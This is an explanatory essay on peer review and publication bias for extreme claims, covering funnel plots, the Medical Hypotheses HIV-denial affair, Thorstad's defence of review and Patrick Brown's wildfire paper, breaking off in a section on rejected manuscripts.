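# Peer review and extreme claims: whether unconventional predictions are filtered out, and which way publication bias runs for alarming findings

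## How journals and funders select research, and what publication bias means

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript or grant proposal by other researchers, who advise an editor or funder on whether to accept it. Ali and Watson (2016), in *Peer review and the publication process*, date its present form to the nineteenth century and its general adoption to 1967. Leading journals reject most submissions. When Ali and Watson wrote, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was receiving more than 5,000 manuscripts a year and publishing fewer than 5% of them.

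People disagree about how this process affects extreme claims. Such a claim may be unconventional, meaning it contradicts what most specialists in the field believe, or alarming, meaning it implies more harm or danger than the field's usual estimate. Many are both. Some critics think reviewers keep these claims out of journals, while others think editors favor striking and frightening results. A third view is that review mostly removes weak work. Testing any of these views requires knowing where a claim can drop out and who decides.

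### The stages at which a result can disappear

Suppose an epidemiologist notices in one factory's health records that workers who handled a common solvent developed kidney disease about twice as often as their colleagues. Most toxicologists consider the solvent safe. The factory is small, so she applies for money to study a dozen more.

A panel of scientists advises on a researcher's grant application, and the funder's staff decide. They can see her plan, early figures and past work, but not the result of the larger study, which has not been done. The chance of funding is poor. When two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation asked for short preliminary proposals, about 75% went no further, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots among proposals that are too close to the funding line for its ranking to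 separate.

Researchers sometimes carry out a study even after a funder turns it down. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, studied applicants to Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs researchers' survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Whether unsuccessful applicants went ahead with their studies depended more on how much time they had for research than on their other resources.

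If the larger study goes ahead, the researchers see the result first, and they alone decide whether to write it up. TESS lists every experiment it has run, so outsiders can trace the unpublished ones. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 TESS experiments. Roughly 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, where most or all of the hypotheses failed. Researchers had never written up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments they did write up, the strength of the result had no significant relation to publication. Of the 26 researchers who explained why they had dropped a null result, 15 believed it had no chance of publication. Moniz and colleagues found the same reluctance in later TESS projects, but much less of it.

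Editors may still prefer significant results. For *The role of results in deciding to publish*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023) asked authors, reviewers and editors about two imaginary studies, one with a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would seldom produce if there were no real effect) and one without. On average, authors said they were 25 percentage points more likely to write up and submit the significant result, reviewers 14 points more likely to recommend publishing it, and editors 17 points more likely to accept it. Few of the people invited replied, and answers about imaginary papers are weaker evidence than what happens to real ones. But the TESS researchers may have held back the null results they thought least publishable, which would make editors look more even-handed than they are.

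For the solvent, this stage probably favours the alarming result, because a team that finds a clear excess of kidney disease has a paper to write, while a team at another factory that finds no excess may move on to other work.

Once the epidemiologist submits her manuscript, an editor decides whether to send it to reviewers. Some selective journals reject more than half of submissions at this stage, which is called desk rejection. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, the editor often decides from the title, the abstract and a brief inspection. *Desk Rejection Decisions* (Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the three chief editors of the *International Journal of Public Health* independently judged the same 30 manuscripts. They rejected 47%, 80% and 60%, and all three agreed on only 43% of the manuscripts. If each had decided at random at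 those same rates, they would have agreed on about 27%. They differed mostly over criteria such as "novelty" and "originality", which the journal had never objectively defined. The three editors take monthly turns screening submissions, so whether a manuscript reaches reviewers could depend on the month it is submitted.

Two or three specialists then read the whole manuscript, usually without the raw data. They know who wrote it in single-blind review, the most common kind in biomedicine. Double-blind review withholds the authors' names, although the subject and the self-citations may reveal them. Reviewers of the solvent paper might object that the exposed workers were older, or handled other chemicals too. These objections may be sound, or they may come from a conviction that the solvent is safe. The editor has no agreed standard for telling a good review from a poor one, as *The present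 and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Reviewers advise the editor, who makes the decision knowing what they wrote, who they are, and what else is competing for space. Some organisers have made this step nearly automatic. At the 2021 meeting of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, organisers rejected 2,615 of 7,133 papers after two confident negative reviews, with no chance for the authors to reply. A natural experiment suggested that only 2.9% of those papers would have been accepted after the full process. That figure measures agreement between early and late stages of the same review, not whether the papers were right. Rejection by one journal is rarely final. Künzli and colleagues note that most authors resubmit elsewhere, and that a second or third journal ends up publishing the work.

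The last hurdle comes years later, when a regulator or an expert panel assesses the solvent. The assessors see mainly the published literature, and they apply sometimes contentious rules about which studies count. In *How EPA's method for assessing study quality* (2020), UCSF PRHE, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that the US Environmental Protection Agency's way of scoring studies can exclude critical evidence about chemicals. Any rule strict enough to exclude badly designed studies will probably also exclude some correct warnings, so judging the complaint requires an estimate of how many of each the rule removes.

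### Novelty, risk, contradiction and alarm

The solvent finding is alarming and contradicts accepted belief. It is not especially novel, and the study behind it was unlikely to fail, since a survey of a dozen factories would have given an answer either way. People who discuss peer review often fail to distinguish these four properties.

Most large studies of publishing define novelty as an unusual combination of cited journals or keywords. A historian who used ecologists' method for estimating unseen species to work out how many medieval manuscripts have been lost would score high on such a measure without upsetting or frightening anyone. Risk of failure is the chance that a project produces nothing usable. A trial of a standard drug in a very rare disease may never recruit enough patients, even if its question and methods are conventional.

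A medical finding can contradict earlier evidence without being alarming. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) recounts how a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies) of small trials found that intravenous magnesium reduced deaths after a heart attack. A very large trial called ISIS-4 then found no evidence of benefit. The treatment was familiar, and the trial was big enough to be informative whatever it found. Its result took away a hoped-for benefit but revealed no new danger.

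A finding can also be alarming without being unconventional. If a longer follow-up of asbestos workers, using the usual methods, moved the expected number of deaths from the middle of the accepted range towards its upper end, the news would be bad, but no specialist would have to give up a belief.

The distinctions matter because researchers have measured some of these properties far more often than others. The epidemiologist would learn little about her own prospects from evidence that reviewers mark down unusual combinations of citations.

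### What publication bias is

Publication bias occurs when a result's direction, size or significance affects whether it is published, so that the published literature misrepresents the research done. *Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (2026) distinguishes bias in what authors submit from bias in what editors accept, which it calls "publication reception bias". The TESS figures are mostly evidence of bias in what authors submit.

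Selection for significance alone favours any clear result, whichever way it points. Statisticians call this two-tailed selection. Under one-tailed selection, a result gains an advantage only if it is significant and also points in the favoured direction. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) expresses the strength of one-tailed selection as a ratio:

η = (probability of publishing an affirmative result) ÷ (probability of publishing any other result)

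"Affirmative" here means a positive estimate with a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. An η of 1 means there is no selection, while an η of 5 means an affirmative study is five times as likely to be published as any other.

The two kinds distort the published evidence differently. Where theory allows for effects in both directions, researchers can publish significant results of either sign, and the published average may stay close to the truth even though small, statistically insignificant estimates are missing. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) treats this as the more benign case, but it is benign only when the true effect is near zero. If the solvent does some harm, chance will push more studies past the significance threshold in the harmful direction than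 in the protective one, and the published average will overstate the harm even if nobody prefers alarming results.

Journals can select for large effects directly, when an editor wants a big number, but the significance threshold also favors them. An estimate usually counts as significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. A small study with a standard error of 0.3 needs an effect of about 0.6, while a large one with a standard error of 0.05 needs only about 0.1. The small studies that pass are the ones that happened to overestimate the effect. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, estimated this inflation across more than 68,000 meta-analyses. Correcting for selection reduced the median effect size from 0.62 to 0.43 standard deviations in the environmental sciences and from 0.24 to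 0.13 in medicine. The corrections depend on a model of how selection works, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

Publication bias can occur even when every study is published. Phillips (2004), in *Publication bias in situ*, argued that researchers' choices about which analyses to run and report may distort the literature more than unpublished studies do.

The word "positive" causes much confusion here. In a drug trial, a positive result usually means that the drug works, which is reassuring. In a study of a chemical, a positive association means that people exposed to more of it had more disease. A preference for publishing positive results would therefore make medicines look more effective, and chemicals more harmful, than they are. BCPP, a group that campaigns against environmental causes of breast cancer, accepts that studies with positive associations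 are more likely to be published, even though this weakens its case. It adds that small studies can miss real but modest risks.

A drug's side effects can be a significant result that its makers would prefer not to find, so they too may go unreported. Cochrane's *Bias due to missing results in a synthesis* (2021), training material from the organisation that sets standards for medical reviews, reports that when studies lacked a result on a review's main outcome, reviewers suspected selective non-reporting in 50% of cases where the outcome was a benefit and 63% where it was a harm. The two figures come from separate surveys, so the gap between them may mean little, but selective non-reporting clearly affects harms too.

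### How to read a funnel plot

Researchers use funnel plots to look for missing studies. Each point on the chart is a study, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, so the largest studies are at the top. Small studies' estimates vary more by chance, so without bias the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. About 95% of them should fall inside a triangle drawn 1.96 standard errors either side of the pooled estimate.

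Imagine such a plot for twenty studies of the solvent, with more kidney disease to the right. If the small studies that found no excess stayed in drawers, the bottom left corner will be empty and the average of the rest will exaggerate the danger. A common test for this pattern, named after the epidemiologist Matthias Egger, fits a line through the studies:

estimate = b₁ + b₀ × standard error

If b₀ is close to zero, small and large studies agree on average. If it is well above zero, the less precise studies report larger effects.

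The test can detect only that the plot is lopsided, and missing studies are just one possible cause. Sterne and colleagues list several others. Small trials are often less rigorous, and weak methods tend to inflate effects. Small trials may also enrol sicker patients, who have more to gain, or deliver the treatment more thoroughly. Chance can also produce a lopsided plot, especially when there are few studies, and Sterne and colleagues advise against using the test on fewer than ten.

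The funnel plot of the magnesium trials was very lopsided. Many of the benefits in the small trials were not statistically significant, however, so a preference for significant results cannot fully explain the shape. Sterne and colleagues think it more plausible that the small trials had flaws, or that magnesium gave no further benefit once aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs had become standard. The result also depended on how the trials were pooled. An analysis that assumed one true effect gave ISIS-4 90% of the weight and found no effect of magnesium. When the effect was allowed to vary between trials, the small studies dominated and magnesium appeared to save lives.

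In studies of chemicals, the points at the top of the funnel are not always the most reliable, because a large study built on routine records may control for other causes of disease less well than a small study designed for the purpose. A symmetrical funnel can also be missing studies, since selection that favors significant results in either direction can hollow out the middle and leave the two sides balanced.

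### Why forecasts are harder to review than findings

Reviewers of the solvent study can ask how the team measured exposure and whether the exposed workers smoked more. Another team can repeat the work elsewhere. Much of this scrutiny can happen before there are any results. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Registered Report format, in which editors commit to publishing a study before anyone knows its outcome. The share of null findings rose substantially in some psychology journals that adopted it. The format works because author and reviewer can agree beforehand on what the experiment will measure and what each outcome would mean, and because the data will soon arrive.

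A forecast of how many people the solvent will have killed by 2060 cannot be compared with the outcome for decades. Reviewers can check the inputs and the arithmetic, and they can ask how well the same method predicted earlier events, but they cannot check whether the relationships seen so far will hold in conditions not yet observed. If two reviewers disagree about that, they have no experiment to settle it, and each is likely to fall back on existing beliefs. This probably puts unconventional forecasts at the greatest disadvantage, since they often differ from the usual estimate in this kind of assumption.

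Waiting to see what happens does not always show whether a forecast was sound. A forecaster who makes hundreds of short-range predictions builds up a record that others can score, but a single warning about a rare event leaves very little to score. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, they give 90% and 99% probabilities to it not happening. If it does not happen, the likelihood ratio (the probability of the outcome under one forecast divided by its probability under the other) favours the second forecaster by only 1.1. An editor who had rejected the 10% forecast as alarmist would learn almost nothing from that outcome about whether the rejection was right.

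## Three views of what peer review does to extreme claims

Later events seldom show whether an editor was right to reject an extreme claim, so people argue about peer review largely from principle and a few famous cases.

### Review as a barrier to unconventional ideas

David Horrobin, a British medical researcher and entrepreneur, made the case against peer review in a 1990 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He argued that peer review should also encourage innovation, not only control quality as most writers on the subject assumed. In his view, medicine exists to cure, relieve and comfort patients, so the review of medical research should help bring better ways of doing those things into use. A system can succeed at either quality control or encouraging innovation while failing at the other.

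The two aims conflict because a new idea usually has less evidence behind it than an established one, so a strict search for faults counts against it even when the reviewer has no prejudice. Prejudice may add to the problem. After reviewing 68 papers on the subject, Armstrong (1997), in *Peer Review for Journals*, concluded that review improves quality but seems to discourage important innovations, because reviewers often judge findings defective when they conflict with current beliefs. If that is right, a sound dissenting paper will get much the same reviews as a bad one.

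Horrobin later narrowed his criticism. In *Something Rotten at the Core of Science?* (2001), he wrote that a determined author can publish most modestly competent studies somewhere because there are so many journals. He worried more about grants. A project may have only two or three realistic funders, whose reviewers often overlap, and if all the funders refuse, the research may never happen.

The number of attempts makes a large difference. Suppose an unconventional paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each journal, and each decision is independent. Submitting it to ten journals gives it a 65% chance of acceptance somewhere. Three grant applications at the same odds give only a 27% chance of funding, and less if the same people review all three.

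Horrobin's main evidence was a study by Peter Rothwell and Christopher Martyn of reviews at two neuroscience journals. Reviewers of the same manuscript agreed no more than chance at one journal, and only slightly more at the other. Horrobin reasoned that truly innovative work probably does worse than chance, since most reviewers belong to the mainstream. Rothwell and Martyn's figures cannot show that, because disagreement among reviewers is a different fault from a shared prejudice against new ideas. Disagreement even gives some protection against prejudice, since an author whose reviewers differ at random will eventually get a sympathetic one.

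Horrobin also asked whether peer review explained why, in his own field, drugs for depression and schizophrenia were no more effective than those of the 1950s. It might, but the diseases may also be hard to treat, and he had no comparison that could distinguish between the two explanations.

Bruce Charlton, a professor of theoretical medicine who shared Horrobin's views, preferred a filter that he called "peer usage" in *Conflicts of Interest in Medical Science*. In peer usage, scientists judge published work by testing it against later observations. He accepted that this is slow and expensive, but thought it more reliable than opinions gathered beforehand. Peer usage suits a claim about how a drug acts, which a laboratory can test within months or years, but it gives no early help with a forecast for 2060.

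### The *Medical Hypotheses* affair

Horrobin had put his ideas into practice in 1975 by founding *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal without peer review. The editor alone chose the papers, occasionally after asking a member of the advisory board, and favoured radical, interesting or dissenting ideas. Charlton (2010) recounts that Horrobin picked him as successor and that he became editor in 2003, a year after the journal passed to the publisher Elsevier.

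In 2009 Charlton published a paper by Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had argued for more than twenty years that HIV does not cause AIDS. The paper attacked a Harvard study's estimate of how many South Africans died because their government withheld antiretroviral drugs. Part of it was an ordinary dispute about data. The economist Robin Hanson, who had also published in the journal, wrote in *RIP Medical Hypotheses* that Duesberg had found official South African death statistics at odds with the estimate, and that the Harvard study's author had replied that those statistics were unreliable. But the paper also argued that antiretroviral drugs were toxic and that nobody had proved that HIV causes AIDS. These claims were extremely unconventional, though the message about the virus was reassuring.

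Another journal, the *Journal of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndromes*, had already rejected Duesberg's paper. *AIDS Denialism, Medical Hypotheses, and The University of California's Investigation* (2010), by the campaign group AIDSTruth, reports that a reviewer there found Duesberg had misreported a 2006 study in *The Lancet*, citing it as evidence that antiviral treatment had not reduced deaths. The study compared patients who began treatment in different years, so it could not show whether treated patients live longer than untreated ones. The share who died within their first year on the drugs was small throughout, and fell from 2.2% to 1.3%. The reviewer also objected that the paper did not disclose a co-author's work for a vitamin manufacturer who attacked antiretrovirals as toxic. According to POZ, a magazine for people living with HIV, the reviewer warned that publication could expose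 Duesberg and his colleagues to charges of scientific misconduct.

Duesberg sent the paper to *Medical Hypotheses* on 9 June 2009. According to AIDSTruth, he had not dealt with the main criticisms. Charlton accepted the paper two days later.

HIV researchers complained to Elsevier, which withdrew the paper along with another by Marco Ruggiero of the University of Florence. *The Lancet*, another Elsevier journal, then ran a review in which all five anonymous reviewers rejected both papers, according to Corbyn (2010), *Implement peer review or resign, controversial journal's editor told*. Charlton called the review a "show trial". Elsevier dismissed him in May 2010 after he refused to introduce peer review. His successor, Mehar Manku, promised to keep the journal's radical aims while adding review, according to Akst's *New editor for Medical Hypotheses*. Berkeley investigated Duesberg over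 the paper and cleared him.

Defenders of peer review can point to the misreported *Lancet* study. Checking what that study compared doesn't require an opinion about HIV. A specialist reviewer caught the error before publication, while an editor choosing papers for their interest let it through. The subject also mattered because a mistaken medical idea can do great damage once a government acts on it. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa had invited Duesberg onto an advisory panel in 2000, and AIDSTruth cites two separate estimates that Mbeki's policies caused between 300,000 and 400,000 avoidable early deaths by 2005. Those deaths came before the 2009 paper, so they don't measure the harm its publication did.

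Critics of peer review can point to Elsevier's withdrawal notice, which cited the paper's quality but also opinions that could damage global public health. True claims may be damaging too. Corbyn's *Publisher attempts to rein in radical medical journal* (2010) reported that an unnamed panel of scientists advising Elsevier had proposed a "safety net" against ideas that were baseless, untestable or potentially harmful. The panel asked whether the publisher would want articles supporting ideas such as racism and eugenics "even if offered strong proof of concept". A publisher applying that principle would knowingly exclude some claims whether or not they were true.

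Ruggiero's paper is also embarrassing for Elsevier. According to Corbyn, it argued that the Italian health ministry behaved as if it doubted that HIV was the sole cause of AIDS, but did not itself deny the link between the two. Ruggiero suspected that the word "denialism" in the title had ruined the paper's chances from the start. The complaint about AIDS denial did not fit the paper, though the reviewers may have had other good reasons to reject it.

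Charlton's defence was that, to keep Duesberg out, he would have had to be completely certain that Duesberg was completely wrong. Someone of Duesberg's ability might have noticed a real problem even if most of what he said was mistaken. One can write the choice as a simple rule:

publish if p × B > (1 − p) × H

Here p is the probability that the dissenter has noticed something real, B is the benefit of publishing if so, and H is the harm of publishing if not. Charlton's standard makes sense if H is close to zero. He expected other scientists either to ignore the paper, as they had largely ignored Linus Pauling's views on vitamin C, or to refute it in the journal. If the harm is substantial, a small chance of being right is not enough, because if p is one in a thousand, B has to be about a thousand times H. Critics had reason to think the harm was more than zero, since the medical index MEDLINE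 listed the journal and readers could easily have assumed that its papers had passed review.

Charlton also defended the journal's record. In 2005 it had published a letter in which Eric Altschuler suggested that survivors of the 1918 influenza might still be immune to the virus. Researchers later found survivors with antibodies, used their cells to make a serum that protected mice, and published the work in *Nature*. The journal's impact factor, a measure of average citations per paper, rose from about 0.6 to 1.4 under Charlton. William Bains, a board member Akst interviewed in *Q&A*, took the increase as proof that scientists found the journal useful. He said traditional review will always select against boundary-pushing work because some reviewer will not believe it.

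A handful of successes in 35 years is weak evidence of how well the editors chose, and nobody knows whether reviewers would have rejected Altschuler's letter. Citations show that people discussed the journal's ideas, which was its purpose, but not that the ideas were right.

*Peer review versus editorial review and their role in innovative science* (2012), published after the journal had changed, offers a more modest defence. It accepts that peer review removes badly made work, especially in the experimental sciences, but objects that reviewers may block controversial hypotheses or force them into line with accepted opinion. It asks Elsevier to restore the old system. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not exempt Duesberg's paper from peer review, because that paper made claims about published data as well as offering a hypothesis.

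The paper eventually passed peer review, and the *Italian Journal of Anatomy and Embryology* published a revised version in December 2011. Duesberg had first sent that version to more than four other journals. Corbyn (2012), in *Paper denying HIV–AIDS link secures publication*, reported that two reviewers had examined it. One was the journal's editor-in-chief, Paolo Romagnoli, an expert in cell anatomy, who said that speculative conclusions were no reason to reject a paper if they related to its data. POZ reported that a member of the journal's editorial board resigned in protest. Horrobin had been right that a determined author can usually find a journal. Readers who judged the paper only by whether it was peer-reviewed would have trusted it more in 2011 than in 2009, although one critic said it contained no new evidence about South Africa.

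### Review as a sound filter

The Italian journal's two reviewers would not have satisfied the philosopher David Thorstad, who defended peer review in a 2023 essay. The essay criticised effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them publish research on blogs and online forums, including claims that AI has a sizeable chance of soon killing everyone. Thorstad argued that comments from readers and invited experts are not a substitute for peer review because they lack the features that make it work.

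One of these is independence. A scholarly publisher does not normally exist to promote the author's cause, whereas a forum devoted to effective altruism or AI safety may attract readers and commenters who already share its assumptions. Those readers may be intelligent and know the movement's ideas well, but Thorstad wanted reviewers with long experience of the subject itself and a record of publishing on it, which for an essay on biological weapons means people who study those weapons.

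Journals also usually hide the reviewer's identity from the author, so that a junior researcher can criticise a powerful one without fear of retaliation. Thorstad pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, paid experts to review some of its reports but tended to share the reviewers' names with the reports' authors. A reviewer who hoped for more work from the funder would have a reason to soften the criticism, and a stronger reason if the review was going to be public.

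Peer review differs from advice most clearly in its power to stop publication. A critical report can lead a journal's editor to reject a paper or demand changes before accepting it. Thorstad had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after negative reviews. When publication is nearly certain, an author can hear a serious objection and leave the argument unchanged. Comments on a blog post come even later, after the post is published and people have begun to repeat its conclusion.

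Thorstad acknowledged complaints that peer review was slow, cruel, conservative and sometimes arbitrary. But he noted that most of its academic critics still publish in peer-reviewed journals, and he cited a survey in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review was unnecessary. He also cited studies in which grant proposals and economics papers that reviewers rated more highly later received more citations.

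The survey shows that researchers value peer review, but they may be inclined to approve of a system they have built their careers under. The citation studies are better evidence, because reviewers gave their ratings before anyone could count citations, but they are still weak evidence about unconventional claims. Citations come largely from specialists in the same field, and if those specialists share a mistaken belief, they may reject a correct dissenting paper in review and later ignore it.

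Thorstad applied his standard to his own blog, advising readers who wanted to understand peer review to stop reading it and turn to the scholarly literature. He wrote that an average blog post took him about four hours and an average academic paper about four months.

An extreme claim that has avoided peer review might deserve less trust for two reasons. Nobody with the power to require corrections has checked it for errors, and the author may have avoided journals because the work would have failed review. The first reason applies whatever the author's motives. The second is weaker, since the author may have wanted to reach the public quickly or may have written something no journal would consider suitable. People have disagreed on this point about *AI 2027*, a scenario published online in 2025.

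Thorstad's standard has a problem when a claim contradicts a whole field. He wanted reviewers to be leading specialists who are independent of the author's community. If a paper argues that toxicologists are wrong to consider a solvent safe, the leading specialists are toxicologists, and many of them will have said in print that the solvent is safe. They are best able to find a flaw in the paper but also have the most to lose if it is right.

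### Journals as buyers of striking results

Patrick Brown complained that journals favor alarming papers so strongly that scientists learn to write them. On 30 August 2023 *Nature* published a study of California wildfires that Brown had led. He and his colleagues used machine learning to estimate how temperature and dryness affect the chance that a fire will burn more than 10,000 acres in a day. They then recalculated the risk for fires from 2003 to 2020 in cooler and warmer climates, holding other conditions constant. They found that human-caused warming had raised the expected frequency of such extreme growth by 25% on average, with effects on individual fires ranging from no change in risk to an increase of more than 400%.

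Six days later Brown published an essay, *I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published*, in The Free Press, an American news and opinion website. He wrote that he had studied only the effect of climate change because he knew that measuring other influences, such as forest management and the number of fires people start, would make the paper less attractive to *Nature*. He was then a new assistant professor and needed prestigious publications. Editors at leading journals had rejected his earlier papers when he departed from what he called the formula.

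Brown described the formula as a set of unspoken rules. A paper should support the view that climate change does pervasive and catastrophic damage and that cutting emissions is the main remedy. It should give little space to practical steps that reduce the damage, such as better forest management. It should also use whichever metric gives the most eye-catching number. In his own paper, Brown could have reported the additional area burned, but he chose the change in risk of an extreme event because that usually produces a larger figure.

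The choice of measure can matter a lot even when every number is correct. Suppose daily values of a weather variable follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and warming raises the average by a tenth of a standard deviation. Most days would feel almost the same. But the share of days more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 13.5 to 18.7 in 10,000, an increase of 38%. A paper could accurately report either a slight shift in the average or a 38% increase in extreme days.

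Brown stood by the paper and thought it advanced understanding of wildfires, though he believed a broader study would have been more useful. The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require any false results. Every paper in a journal could be accurate while the journal as a whole gave readers an exaggerated idea of the danger, because its authors had all learned to ask the questions with the most frightening answers.

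Climate change deniers took Brown's essay as confirmation that scientists cannot be trusted, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A climate scientist wanted to start a debate in academia* (2023). *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, accused Brown of poor research practices and denied that the journal had a preferred narrative. She said *Nature* was especially interested in convincing evidence against a consensus. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2023) collected her replies and those of other scientists. Skipper gave three examples of *Nature* articles that broke Brown's supposed rules. One found that marine heatwaves often had minimal effects on bottom-dwelling fish, and another attributed most of the decline in the Amazon's absorption of carbon to weaker law enforcement. The third was an opinion article about how building materials and design affect the spread of wildfires. Brown replied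 that he had said such papers were harder to publish, not impossible.

*Nature* had also published the reviewers' comments on Brown's paper. Two of the three reviewers could not recommend the first version. One listed influences on wildfire growth that the study had not directly accounted for, including vegetation, ignition sources and fire management. Brown and his co-authors replied that accounting for every changing factor at once would be very difficult, and defended their narrower question. Skipper said that reviewers had pointed out the missing variables and that the authors had argued against including them.

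Brown disputed this in *Correcting the Record Regarding My Essay in The Free Press*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where he then worked. He went through the comments one by one and argued that the reviewers had worried about whether other influences would distort his estimate of the effect of temperature, and had not asked him to project changes in forest management or ignitions. The passages he quotes support that reading. One reviewer did ask for another variable in the projections, but it was humidity, which is part of the climate.

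Even so, the comments do not show that *Nature* wanted an alarming paper. Brown had chosen the narrow question before submitting, and he said that no editor or reviewer had pressed him to emphasise climate change. Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, said Brown was "whistleblowing on himself". Steven Davis, one of Brown's co-authors, said nobody knew whether *Nature* would have rejected a different paper, and Brown conceded that he could not be certain. His earlier rejections are some evidence that it would have, but they could have had other causes.

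The affair does show that a scientist's beliefs about editors can shape a study before it reaches them. The TESS researchers did much the same when they abandoned null results because they expected journals to reject them. If the belief is accurate, journals are influencing research in a way that doesn't appear in their rejection records, but if it is mistaken, authors are producing the bias themselves.

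Brown's second explanation for his choice was that a study including changes in forest management and ignitions would probably have been inconclusive about whether wildfires would get better or worse, and that journals prefer clear findings. That preference would be a different kind of bias, two-tailed selection, which favors clear results whether they are alarming or reassuring. Skipper's example of the fish that marine heatwaves barely affected fits it well.

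Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had tried to measure the direction of the bias some years earlier. In *Evidence for "Publication Bias" concerning Global Warming in Science and Nature*, Michaels (2008) assumed that if existing forecasts of climate change and its effects are unbiased, new findings should be as likely to raise them as to lower them. He surveyed papers in *Science* and *Nature* to test this. A Cato Institute article summarises the result as an overwhelming tendency to publish findings that climate change was worse than expected. Michaels warned that the bias would carry over into official assessments and government policy.

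His reasoning resembles a test of whether a coin is fair. If ten independent papers each had an even chance of raising or lowering a forecast, the chance that at least nine would raise it is about 1%. But papers are not always independent. If nine of them relied on the same new satellite measurements, they would be closer to one toss than to nine.

An unbiased forecast requires the expected change to be zero, but upward and downward revisions need not be equally common, because their size also matters. If nine papers each raise a warming forecast by 0.1°C and the tenth lowers it by 0.9°C, the changes cancel out, even though 90% of the papers made the forecast more alarming.

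The argument depends mostly on the assumption that existing forecasts are unbiased. If they were too mild, accurate new research would mostly report that things were worse than expected. Some scholars think scientists lean towards mild estimates, a tendency they call erring on the side of least drama. Michaels believed the opposite. In his 2010 *Testimony of Patrick J. Michaels to the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*, he told Congress that greenhouse warming was running clearly below the average forecast of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If he was right, a run of upward revisions would be even more suspicious. Either way, counting papers cannot settle whether publication is biased without also comparing the forecasts with what happened.

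The Cato Institute found further support in a 2017 study of 120 articles on how marine life responds to climate change. Christian Harlos and his colleagues found no firm evidence that insignificant results were going unpublished. But they did find that authors tended to put large, significant effects in their abstracts and leave smaller ones in the body of the paper, especially in high-impact journals. This is a reason for caution about abstracts, but it concerns the size of effects more than their direction. Cato's support is also partly circular, because one of the passages it quotes relies on Michaels's own paper.

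### Where the views part

Brown complained that journals favour papers that agree with the mainstream, and also that they favour frightening ones. These charges are easy to confuse in a field where most specialists already expect serious harm, because a single paper can fit both descriptions. The earlier solvent study separates them, because most toxicologists think the solvent is safe. If reviewers penalise dissent, the epidemiologist's finding of kidney disease will be hard to publish. If editors favour alarming results, it will have an advantage. If peer review is a sound filter, publication will depend mainly on how well she measured exposure and ruled out other causes.

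Much of the disagreement is about whether specialists can tell a mistaken claim from an unfamiliar one. Thorstad trusts them to do so more often than not, while Horrobin and Charlton thought specialists' existing beliefs would interfere with their judgment. People also disagree about whether editors count surprise in a paper's favour. Skipper says *Nature* welcomes convincing evidence against a consensus, but a critic of review will ask who decides whether the evidence is convincing.

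Part of the dispute is about values. Charlton would have accepted many false papers to get an occasional important one, but the HIV researchers who complained to Elsevier would not. Better data on reviewers' error rates would help estimate how many false papers would be published for each important one, but people could still disagree about how much a published falsehood matters.

The table shows what we would expect to find if each view were broadly correct. Its comparisons assume papers of similar quality, which researchers can arrange in an experiment but seldom find in a journal's records. Those records could also fail to show a preference for alarming findings if authors, like Brown, adapt their work before submitting it. Different views can be true of different stages or fields. For example, a funder might avoid unconventional projects while a journal competes for striking results.

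| Evidence | If review suppresses unconventional claims | If review is a sound filter | If journals reward striking results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission records | Papers that contradict the field fail more often than equally good conventional ones | Rejected papers prove weaker than accepted ones, whatever their conclusions | Papers with large or frightening results succeed more often than equally good papers with dull ones |
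| Reviewer experiments | Reviewers rate the same methods lower when the result contradicts their beliefs | Reviewers catch planted errors and rate the same methods alike, whatever the result | Reviewers and editors rate the same methods higher when the result is clearer, larger or more alarming |
| Meta-analyses | The missing studies are mostly those that contradict the accepted view | Few sound studies are missing, and published averages agree with large, rigorous studies | Correcting for missing studies shrinks the published effects, including estimates of harm |
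| Track record of warnings | Journals or funders turned away many warnings that later proved correct | Warnings that passed review prove more accurate than those that avoided it | Published warnings prove too severe on average |

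## Whether peer review picks better work, and how consistently

If peer review is a sound filter, the work reviewers favour should turn out better than the work they reject. Most researchers who have tested this measured quality by citations, the number of later papers that refer to a paper, because citations are easy to count.

### What became of rejected papers

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62, and other journals later published most of the rest. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), accepted papers tended to receive more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after review tended to receive more than papers that editors rejected without outside review. But the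 three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without outside review.

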